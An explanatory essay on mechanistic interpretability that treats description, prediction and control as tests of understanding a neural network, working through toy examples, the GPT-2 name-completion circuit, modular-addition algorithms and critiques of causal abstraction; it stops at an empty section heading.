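# Description, prediction and control as tests of understanding a neural network

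## Three ways to show that a neural network is understood

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by automatic training, and only in small part on rules written by a programmer. Such networks recognise faces, play board games and produce the text of chatbots. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that designers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Reading their code therefore doesn't reveal the reason for a particular output. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Its mechanistic branch looks for the internal mechanisms behind the behaviour, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as features, circuits and learned algorithms.

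Researchers sometimes claim to understand a neural network, or more often one small part of it. They support the claim by describing the mechanism accurately, predicting what the network will do on inputs they have not seen, or changing its behaviour as they intended. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others.

### Networks and the tools for studying them

Take an invented network that labels photographs "cat" or "dog". A photograph enters as a long list of numbers, and these pass through layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

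a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and a is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed. Activations differ from one photograph to the next.

Suppose one neuron receives two numbers, which measure how strongly a left-slanting edge and a right-slanting edge appear at the same spot. Both weights are 1 and the constant is −1.2. A pointed ear at that spot gives inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, so the activation is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.5. If only the left-slanting edge is there, the sum is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, so the activation is zero. The neuron therefore responds where the two edges meet, which in these photographs is mostly at the tips of ears.

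"Pointed ear" is a feature, meaning a property of the input (or of the coming output) that the network represents. The two edge detectors, the ear neuron and its connection to the "cat" score form a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) discusses an example from a real network, a circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. This circuit formed during training, without anyone designing it.

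Most features are harder to find than this, because they do not sit in single neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many researchers now think a feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, each of which is also part of the patterns for other features. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate these patterns. An SAE is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations by combining a few items from a large dictionary of features. In the example, one dictionary item might be active whenever a pointed ear is in view. With different settings, the SAE might instead produce three items, for upright ears, tilted ears and ears in profile. Researchers have no settled principle for choosing between the coarser and the finer dictionary.

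Four further tools work by interfering with the network.

- Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the ear neuron's 0.5 becomes zero and the label changes from "cat" to "dog", the neuron mattered for that photograph.
- Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. A researcher records the 0.5 from a cat photograph, inserts it while the network processes a dog photograph, and sees whether the label changes.
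- Steering alters activations while the network runs in order to change what it does. Adding 0.5 to the ear neuron on every photograph would push the labels towards "cat".
- Model editing alters the weights themselves. Halve the ear neuron's two weights, and the photograph above gives 0.45 + 0.4 − 1.2, which is negative, so the neuron stays at zero for that photograph on every later run.

### Why complete access is not enough

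Anyone with a network's weights can compute every activation for any input and try any of these interventions. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. Such access can make understanding a network seem like a problem that is already solved, or one that only requires patience.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue otherwise. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. After training, millions of weights hold what the network has learned about how objects look. Every weight can be inspected, but Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who could explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

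Lillicrap and Kording base their diagnosis on compression. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable, and a person who knows them understands how to play. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that none exists, because any short list would leave out many other rules that would each improve play a little. They expect recognition of everyday objects to resemble Go. What people know about balloons (rubber or foil, often in the hands of children or clowns) follows from no general principle, so a network with the same knowledge must store it piece by piece. They cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. These attempts could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and a person could not read even the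 shrunken networks.

The first half of this argument is hard to dispute. A full list of weights is a complete description of a network, but it leaves the ordinary questions about the network unanswered. The second half, that understanding requires a compact summary and that a capable network may not have one, is more of a conjecture. Lillicrap and Kording say only that compactness has been necessary "so far", and they allow that someone may eventually understand an ImageNet network. Their argument also concerns whole networks, and a single circuit may compress well even if the network around it does not.

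They do set a useful standard for success. They say a good intermediate language for describing networks would let people write a powerful network directly as code, with no training. In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI aimed at this standard on a small scale in the study behind Rabiza's curve-detector example. They tried to state the circuit's algorithm in terms a person could follow, and then to build that algorithm into a new network from scratch.

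Physics gives more reason for hope. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure summarise it well enough for accurate prediction and control. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be summarised this way, because gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime. The weights of a trained network are not interchangeable either, so the same doubt applies to them, but some of the network's behaviours may still depend on a few summary quantities.

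### The three tests

Researchers support the claim that they understand a neural network with description, prediction or control. If access to the network is not enough to show that they understand it, each of these can serve as a test.

A description test checks whether an account of a network's internal mechanism matches the computation the network performs. For the invented classifier, the account might be that two edge detectors feed an ear neuron, which raises the "cat" score. A researcher can check this by reading the relevant weights, ablating the edge detectors to see whether the ear neuron goes to zero, or patching the ear neuron to see how the score changes. Researchers usually call the degree of match "faithfulness" and have several formal ways of scoring it.

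A description test requires an account of the network's mechanism, though philosophers often use "description" for something weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can portray a species with perfect accuracy and explain nothing about it. Even a true account of the mechanism can be inadequate. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, observe that one could write out a language model (the kind of network behind a chatbot) as one enormous mathematical function. This function would be correct in every detail but useless for explaining why the model gave a particular answer.

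Even in biology, philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse included channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but left out the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. The philosopher Carl Craver therefore regards the model as a sketch of a mechanism. Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

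A prediction test checks whether an account correctly forecasts activations or behaviour on inputs that were not used to form it. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Douglas ties prediction to what the predictor knows rather than to when events occur, and contrasts it with accommodation, or fitting an account to evidence already in hand. A photograph from 1990 is therefore a fair test of the ear account as long as it played no part in forming that account.

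A control test checks whether an account lets someone change a network's behaviour as intended without unintended changes. Suppose the classifier labels pointed-eared dogs as cats. Someone who understands the ear circuit should be able to correct this, and the network should still recognise cats afterwards. The second requirement matters because it is easy to stop a network from labelling images as cats by damaging it.

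### What each test leaves open

None of the three tests is specific enough yet to give a result. For example, before anyone can check the claim that the ear account "predicts the classifier", they have to specify five things.

An account of a network might explain only some of its behaviour. It might predict the label correctly but not the numerical score behind it, or explain why the network prefers "cat" to "dog" but not how it finds an animal in the picture at all. Similarly, Williams and colleagues see little sense in looking for the single correct way to divide a network into parts, because one division may suit someone who wants to control outputs and another may suit someone who wants to detect deception.

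A claim about a network should also state the range of inputs it covers. Hooke's law, F = −kX, states that a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses it as an example of a causal relationship that holds only within limits, because a spring will break if someone stretches it too far. The ear account may likewise hold for photographs taken from the front but fail for cartoons or for cats with folded ears. Inputs are out-of-distribution if they are of a kind missing from the data that researchers used to form or test an account. If a claim does not state its range, people may assume that it covers these inputs too.

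The result also depends on which interventions the test permits. If the ear neuron's average activation is 0.2, setting it to zero and setting it to 0.2 are different experiments, and the label may change in only one of them. A control test might permit steering, which lasts for one run, or editing, which lasts until someone reverses it. A forecasting test may permit no interventions, and then a good score gives no information about what an intervention would do.

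How much error is acceptable depends on what the account is for. An account that matches the network on 95 photographs in 100 may be good enough for a general picture of how the network works, but not for a guarantee about a rare case, particularly if all five misses involve the same breed.

A score means little without a baseline. If the network labels 90 per cent of the test photographs "dog", a person who always guesses "dog" will predict its label correctly 90 per cent of the time, and an account that reaches 92 per cent has removed only a fifth of the remaining error. A fair baseline for a description is a circuit of the same size made of randomly chosen components. The baseline for control is whatever an engineer could do without an account of the mechanism, such as training the network further on correctly labelled photographs of pointed-eared dogs. If that works just as well, a successful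 change based on the account is weak evidence of understanding.

### Why success at one test need not carry over

An influential view in the philosophy of science implies that the three tests should mostly agree. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the conditions that preceded it. The stated laws and conditions must be true and empirically testable, and the deduction must require the laws. In one of their examples, the mercury in a thermometer plunged into hot water first drops and then rises. It drops because the heat reaches the glass tube first and widens it, and it rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does.

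Someone who had known these laws and conditions in advance could have predicted the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, a view that became known as the symmetry thesis. They called the difference between the two "pragmatic", because it depends on whether we already know that the event has occurred, as we do when we explain it. They also linked both to control, since the laws that let us anticipate events also let us "control, at least to some extent, the changes in our environment". Douglas notes that Hempel left this passage out when he reprinted the paper in 1965.

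Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, recounts the attacks on the symmetry thesis and separates its two claims: that every explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every prediction could serve as an explanation. The second claim has the more obvious problem. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading predicts a storm, and one can even deduce the storm from the reading and a law, but the reading does not explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Sailors could also forecast the tides from the moon long before Newton explained why this worked. By 1965, Hempel himself regarded the second claim as an open question.

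The flagpole example, which Salmon credits to Sylvain Bromberger, sharpens the problem because the same law allows deductions in both directions. If a pole has height h and the sun stands at angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. When tan θ is 0.5, a 10-metre pole casts a 20-metre shadow. We can also calculate h = s × tan θ and deduce the height from the shadow. Both deductions are valid and use true premises, but only the deduction of the shadow's length explains anything, because the pole produces the shadow and not the other way round.

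Both cases have close counterparts in neural networks. Suppose people mostly photograph their cats on sofas. The rule "if there is a sofa, the network will output 'cat'" could then predict the labels very well even if the network makes no use of sofas, just as the barometer predicts storms without causing them. The flagpole case corresponds to inferring the mechanism from the output. One can often deduce from the label "cat" that the ear neuron was active, but the label did not activate it.

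Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property of the input from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but Millière and Buckner stress that this does not show that the network uses it. They compare probing to throwing letter blocks that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but we would not conclude that the pond represents the word.

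The symmetry thesis's other claim, that explanations could have served as predictions, holds up better. Salmon thinks it is unassailable when the explanation is a strict deduction, but when the laws are statistical, he accepts a counterexample from Michael Scriven. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated, so untreated syphilis explains a case of paresis. But only about a quarter of untreated patients develop it, so the best prediction for any one of them is that they will not. The same thing can happen with chatbots, which usually pick their words partly at random. A researcher might correctly identify the mechanism that raises the chance of a strange reply from one in a thousand to one in four, and still do best by predicting a normal reply every time. A prediction test that scores only single outputs would not capture this achievement,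 so the researcher should forecast how often the strange reply occurs.

Douglas agrees that critics were right to reject a strict symmetry between explanation and prediction, but thinks philosophers overreacted by dropping prediction from their theories of explanation. She proposes that a scientific explanation should help us generate new, testable predictions, and that we should be suspicious of one that doesn't. This seems to be the best general argument for also testing a description of a network by its predictions, since it is easy to fit a story about a mechanism to examples already examined.

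### Explanation as what would happen under intervention

Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) offers a different remedy for the barometer problem. Woodward argues that an explanation must let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. His main example is the electric field around a long charged wire. The textbook derivation gives the strength of the field and lets a physicist work out how the field would change if the wire carried more charge or formed a loop. It also shows that some things make no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

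Woodward restricts the relevant "what if" questions to changes brought about by an intervention. This excludes the sense in which it is true that, if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm. To test whether X causes Y, an ideal intervention must be the sole source of the change in X, must affect Y, if at all, only through X, and must not be correlated with other causes of Y. Moving the barometer's needle by hand meets all three conditions, and no storm follows. Waiting for the needle to fall by itself does not meet them, because the air pressure that moves the needle also affects the weather. The same test applies to the flagpole. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp does not change the pole.

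Such interventions are unusually easy to perform on neural networks, since a researcher can set any activation to any value and rerun the same input. Millière and Buckner apply Woodward's approach to language models and argue that only intervention can reveal which internal representations a model uses. But an intervention can change more than the researcher intended. If the pattern for "pointed ear" shares neurons with the pattern for "whiskers", a strong push along the first may also disturb the second. The label might then change by a route that bypasses ears, which violates Woodward's second condition, and the researcher would be wrong to attribute the change to the ear feature.

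Woodward's account also allows for partial knowledge. To explain, a generalisation must remain stable under some range of interventions, but it need not hold everywhere. Woodward calls this stability invariance. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" is not invariant, because putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime. Hooke's law is invariant within limits, and a claim about a circuit in a neural network may be too.

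Critics of this view, including Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake, have argued that if explanations are better the more "what if" questions they answer, then the most detailed explanation is always the best. This objection matters more for neural networks than for most things. The most detailed account of a network is its weights and the code that runs it, which can answer every such question exactly because anyone can make the change and run the program. Woodward's criterion would then rank highest an account that Lillicrap and Kording say gives no understanding. Woodward has since responded to the objection in general. For networks, it seems sensible to require that an account both give the right answers about interventions and be short enough for a person to use it to reach those answers without simply running the network.

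The three tests overlap because a single intervention can bear on all of them. Suppose a researcher predicts that ablating the ear neuron will change 80 of 100 "cat" labels to "dog", and then ablates it. This is a test of prediction because nobody had seen the result when the researcher made the forecast. It also bears on control because the forecast is about the effect of a deliberate change. If the forecast is correct, it supports the description from which the researcher derived it.

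The tests still measure different abilities. A sofa rule can pass a prediction test that involves no interventions, but it will fail when someone edits a sofa into a picture of a dog. Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is not enough for control, which also requires getting the result somebody wanted. A researcher may correctly predict that removing a certain neuron will wreck the classifier, but not know how to fix its mistakes. Conversely, an engineer may use trial and error to find a steering adjustment that fixes the classifier's mistakes on pointed-eared dogs, but be unable to predict what the next adjustment will do.

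## Testing a description of the mechanism

A description test starts from a hypothesis about which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part does. The researcher ablates the parts that should be irrelevant, or replaces their activations with activations from other inputs, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. If most of it is lost, the hypothesis left out something that matters. If it remains, the hypothesis passes, but a rival hypothesis might pass the same test.

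### A circuit for completing a sentence

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested a proposed circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and words with higher logits are more probable. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of them.

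The proposed circuit uses 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Attention heads are components that move information from one position in a sentence to another. Some heads in the circuit detect that "John" has already occurred. Others use that signal to suppress attention to "John". The "name mover" heads then copy the name that still receives attention, in this case "Mary", to the output.

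To test this, Wang and colleagues had to switch off every head outside the circuit. Setting the outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They therefore replaced each output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. No name is repeated in these sentences, so the average gives no clue to the right answer. An average over the original sentences would still have shown that some name occurs twice.

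### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the whole network and C the circuit, and let F be the average logit difference when only the components in brackets are working normally. C \ K means the circuit without some set of components K, and v is a single component. Wang and colleagues scored their circuit in three ways:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K taken from the circuit.
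- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit on its own kept 87 per cent of the network's performance.

Completeness matters because networks can contain redundant components. Suppose a network has two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to do the task. A description that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. The completeness formula shows the omission when K is the circuit that the researcher found, because removing K leaves nothing in the description, while the network still does the task with the other circuit.

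When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers in GPT-2, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They added these backup heads to the circuit and then looked for further omissions. They could not test every K, since 26 heads alone have more than 67 million subsets. Random sets and sets made up of one type of head gave small gaps. But the circuit failed the hardest completeness test, in which they built K one component at a time, choosing each to widen the gap. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

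The circuit did better on minimality. For every component, the researchers found a set of other components, K, such that removing the component after K changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value. They had to remove K first because removing one of two redundant components may change nothing until the other is gone too.

Faithfulness alone is a poor guide. A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and some heads that make the right answer less likely, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. Yet even random choices of K were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

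The 87 per cent figure is also narrower than it may seem. Between its attention layers GPT-2 has layers of ordinary neurons, and Wang and colleagues left these running in every test. Disabling all of them after the first layer stops the model from doing the task. The score therefore measures the 26 heads together with all of those neurons, whose role the description does not explain. The formula also compares averages, so a circuit could match the network on average while being more confident than the network on some sentences and less confident on others.

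A circuit's measured faithfulness can also depend on the sentences used to test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, for automatically discovered circuits for the same task in GPT-2, the faithfulness of a circuit found on sentences with two people changed considerably on sentences with three.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Removing parts shows which ones matter, but a description should also specify what information each part carries. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, can check this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as testing a hypothesis with resampling that should preserve behaviour. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component of the cat-and-dog classifier passes on only whether a pointed ear is present. A researcher can then take a photograph with a pointed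 ear and replace the component's activation with its activation from any other photograph with a pointed ear. The label should stay the same, however different the rest of the picture is. If the label changes, the component was carrying something else that the network uses.

Wang and colleagues used similar reasoning to test the heads that detect the repeated name. They suspected that these heads pass on where the name first occurred, not which name it is. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions. This had less than 8 per cent of the effect of disrupting the next heads in the circuit, whereas using outputs with altered position information had at least 88 per cent.

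Causal abstraction compares a network with a complete candidate algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory. In this theory, an algorithm describes a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. The usual change is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher runs a "base" input but gives one step the value it would have had on a different "source" input.

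Suppose a puzzle shows two shapes and two faces, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm checks the shapes, checks the faces, and then compares the two results. The base input has two circles, a smile and a frown. The shapes match and the faces don't, so the answer is "no". The source input has a circle, a square and two smiles. Here only the faces match, so the answer is again "no". If the algorithm runs on the base but takes its result for the shapes from the source, neither pair matches and the answer becomes "yes". A network that uses this algorithm should also switch to "yes" when a researcher makes the corresponding swap inside the network. The check is demanding because neither input gives "yes" by itself.

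Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the prediction holds:

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer) / (all swaps tried)

An IIA of 100 per cent means a match on every swap tried. With only two possible answers, guessing would give about 50 per cent.

Usually no single neuron stores the result of a step, so the researcher also needs an alignment map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. For example, the sum of two neurons' activations might encode the result for the shapes (4 for a match, 2 for a mismatch), and their difference might encode the result for the faces (2 for a match, 0 for a mismatch).

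| | Shapes | Faces | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | match | mismatch | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Source | mismatch | match | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Base with the source's sum | mismatch | mismatch | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Copying neuron 1 from the source would change nothing, and copying neuron 2 would change both results. The correct swap is to replace only the sum and then calculate the values the two neurons must have.

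In a real network, nobody knows the right map in advance. A common method, distributed alignment search, finds one by training. It adjusts the map until swaps in the network produce the answers the algorithm predicts, then measures IIA on swaps it did not use for training. This later caused problems, because the method searches for a map that makes the hypothesis look right.

### A network that adds by rotating

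*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually complete description of a small network trained on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was a transformer, like GPT-2, but with a single attention layer followed by 512 neurons. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

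An ordinary clock does addition modulo 12. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three hours is a turn of 90 degrees, so the hand ends at 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network works in a similar way. For inputs a and b and an angle w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it does the following:

1. It turns a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb.
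2. It combines them with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network adds the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The right answer scores 1 on all five, while a wrong answer that scores high on one usually scores low on others.

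The first evidence came from the weights and activations. Nanda and colleagues broke down the network's representation of the input numbers into waves, as one can break down a sound into notes. Waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a notable size, and later parts of the network used five of these frequencies. The weights from the neurons to the output depended almost entirely on ten directions in activation space, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The formulas in step 2 explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the activations along these directions. The cosines in step 3 explained 95 per cent of the variance in the output logits.

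The researchers then replaced parts of the network with the description and measured the loss, which is lower when the network assigns a higher probability to the right answer. Assigning equal probability to each of 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
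| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

The ten directions are enough to do the task, and without them the network does worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not.

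In two of these tests, the simplified network did better than the original. Strictly speaking, this counts against the description, since a perfect description would reproduce the network's errors as well as its successes. But the losses are all so close to zero that the difference hardly matters. What the description leaves out looks like noise, perhaps left over from an earlier stage of training.

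Nanda and colleagues also used the description to study the network's training. The network memorised its examples early but didn't do well on new pairs until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples). This sudden late improvement is known as grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, the researchers found that the rotation algorithm had been forming gradually since about epoch 1,400, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. The jump in accuracy came later, as the network shed what it had memorised.

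### The same answers from different algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that not all networks learn modular addition by rotating. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one standard and one with attention fixed to give every position equal weight. Both solved the task and arranged the numbers in circles, but only the standard one used Nanda and colleagues' rotation algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

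Step 2 of the Clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide. The network with fixed attention used another method, the Pizza, which starts by averaging the positions of the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 (at 300 degrees) and 3 (at 90 degrees) lies near the centre, in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling 15 gives 30 degrees, the position of 1, which is the correct answer. The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the exact centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but a different sum.

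This weakness makes it possible to tell the two algorithms apart. Their scores for a candidate answer c are:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor means that a Pizza network's score for the right answer should fall as the two inputs get closer to being opposite each other, while a Clock network's should not. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0, where the score depends only on the difference between a and b, to 1, where the difference is irrelevant. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one. They also isolated individual circles in the network with fixed attention and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

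That 75 per cent shows that fit scores in general can mislead. A researcher who knew only of the Clock might have accepted it as a rough but basically correct description of a network that works differently, and the circles would have seemed to confirm it.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at levels between fixed and normal. As attention increased, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels. Some networks may combine the two. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks used circles at all, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The researchers did not explain most of the solutions that did not use circles.

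*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the search for common mechanisms from modular addition to other group operations. A group is a set of elements that combine according to certain rules. The possible reorderings of a pack of cards form a group, in which doing one reordering after another is equivalent to a single reordering. The paper proposes a general algorithm that represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, which gives the Clock. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same kind of frequencies in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another. Changing the weights confirmed that the network's accuracy depended on those frequencies.

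Other evidence suggests more variety. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, in earlier work, transformers used far fewer frequencies than simpler networks and changes in training settings led to different circuits, but it argues for one algorithm at a more abstract level. These findings need not conflict. Clock and Pizza both place numbers on circles and use the factor cos(w(a+b−c)), so a coarse description can fit both even though a more detailed one distinguishes them. A claim that two networks use "the same algorithm" should therefore specify the level of detail.

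### Many descriptions of one network

An extra measurement showed which description was right for the Clock and the Pizza, but such a measurement may not always exist. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined identifiability in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

In their main example, Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers searched in two ways.

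They began by listing every possible circuit and running each as a separate network. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. The average was 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the dividing line between "off" and "on" is 0.25, and an AND gate if it is 0.75. Both readings fit the activations, and each can be part of a consistent account of the whole circuit.

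They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each might be. Both algorithms fitted the network with perfect IIA, in 159 different ways in total, so the interventions did not establish which algorithm the network used or where.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many small networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

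It is uncertain how much this matters for larger networks. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so it puts few constraints on an explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, although the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates. The criterion for a valid circuit was also weak, because a circuit had to give the right answers but did not have to pass Wang and colleagues' completeness test. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had the problem, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who thinks the ambiguity disappears in larger networks should explain why it would.

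### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, identified a more basic problem with causal abstraction. They proved that, under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it if the alignment map can be any reversible function. The assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart, that for any given output each layer has some set of activations that produces it, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

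The reason is roughly that an unrestricted map can itself make the network give the answers the algorithm predicts. A swap mixes values from two inputs, often in a combination that never occurs in normal use. Since the activations reveal exactly which inputs were involved, the map can assign to each combination whatever activations will produce the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

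A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find them, so the researchers also tried to train them. They used three kinds of map: one that worked with individual neurons, a linear map that could also use directions in activation space, and a non-linear map that was itself a neural network and could bend the space in complicated ways. On a numerical version of the shapes-and-faces puzzle, the results for the two pairs seemed easy to find with linear maps in early layers but not in the third. With a non-linear map, this difference disappeared and IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. A sufficiently complex map scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights.

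With non-linear maps, language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent on the kind of name-completion task that Wang and colleagues had used, although none of the models could have been using the algorithm being tested. The maps also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that had failed to learn the task. A perfect score can therefore depend more on the map than on how the network works.

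Some matches failed in practice. One algorithm for the puzzle, which copies the first item and computes the answer from it, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small. The name-completion maps also failed on test sentences with names that had not occurred in training.

### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to contain much of the algorithm themselves and fit the common view of features as directions. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, while a powerful non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no formal argument for preferring them, and there is growing evidence that networks store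 some information non-linearly. The dilemma in their title is that a linear map would miss this information, but researchers who relax the restriction have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Even linear maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined language model that correctly writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. The model also has a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, but this neuron is connected to nothing and cannot affect the output. Suppose a researcher chooses a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Suppose also that the verb direction has a value of −0.5 for singular subjects, and that values above zero produce "are". If the researcher copies the value along the combined direction from "woman" into a sentence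 about "man", half of the change of 2 in the gender neuron carries over into the verb direction, which rises from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model writes "are". Gender then appears to control the verb, although only the researcher's map connects the two.

*Parasite Features* reports that the problem also occurs in trained models, where alignment search with linear maps found such spurious features in both verb agreement and two-digit addition. The maps were slightly more flexible than pure rotations, so restricting the map reduces the problem but does not remove it.

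### Simplicity and generalisation

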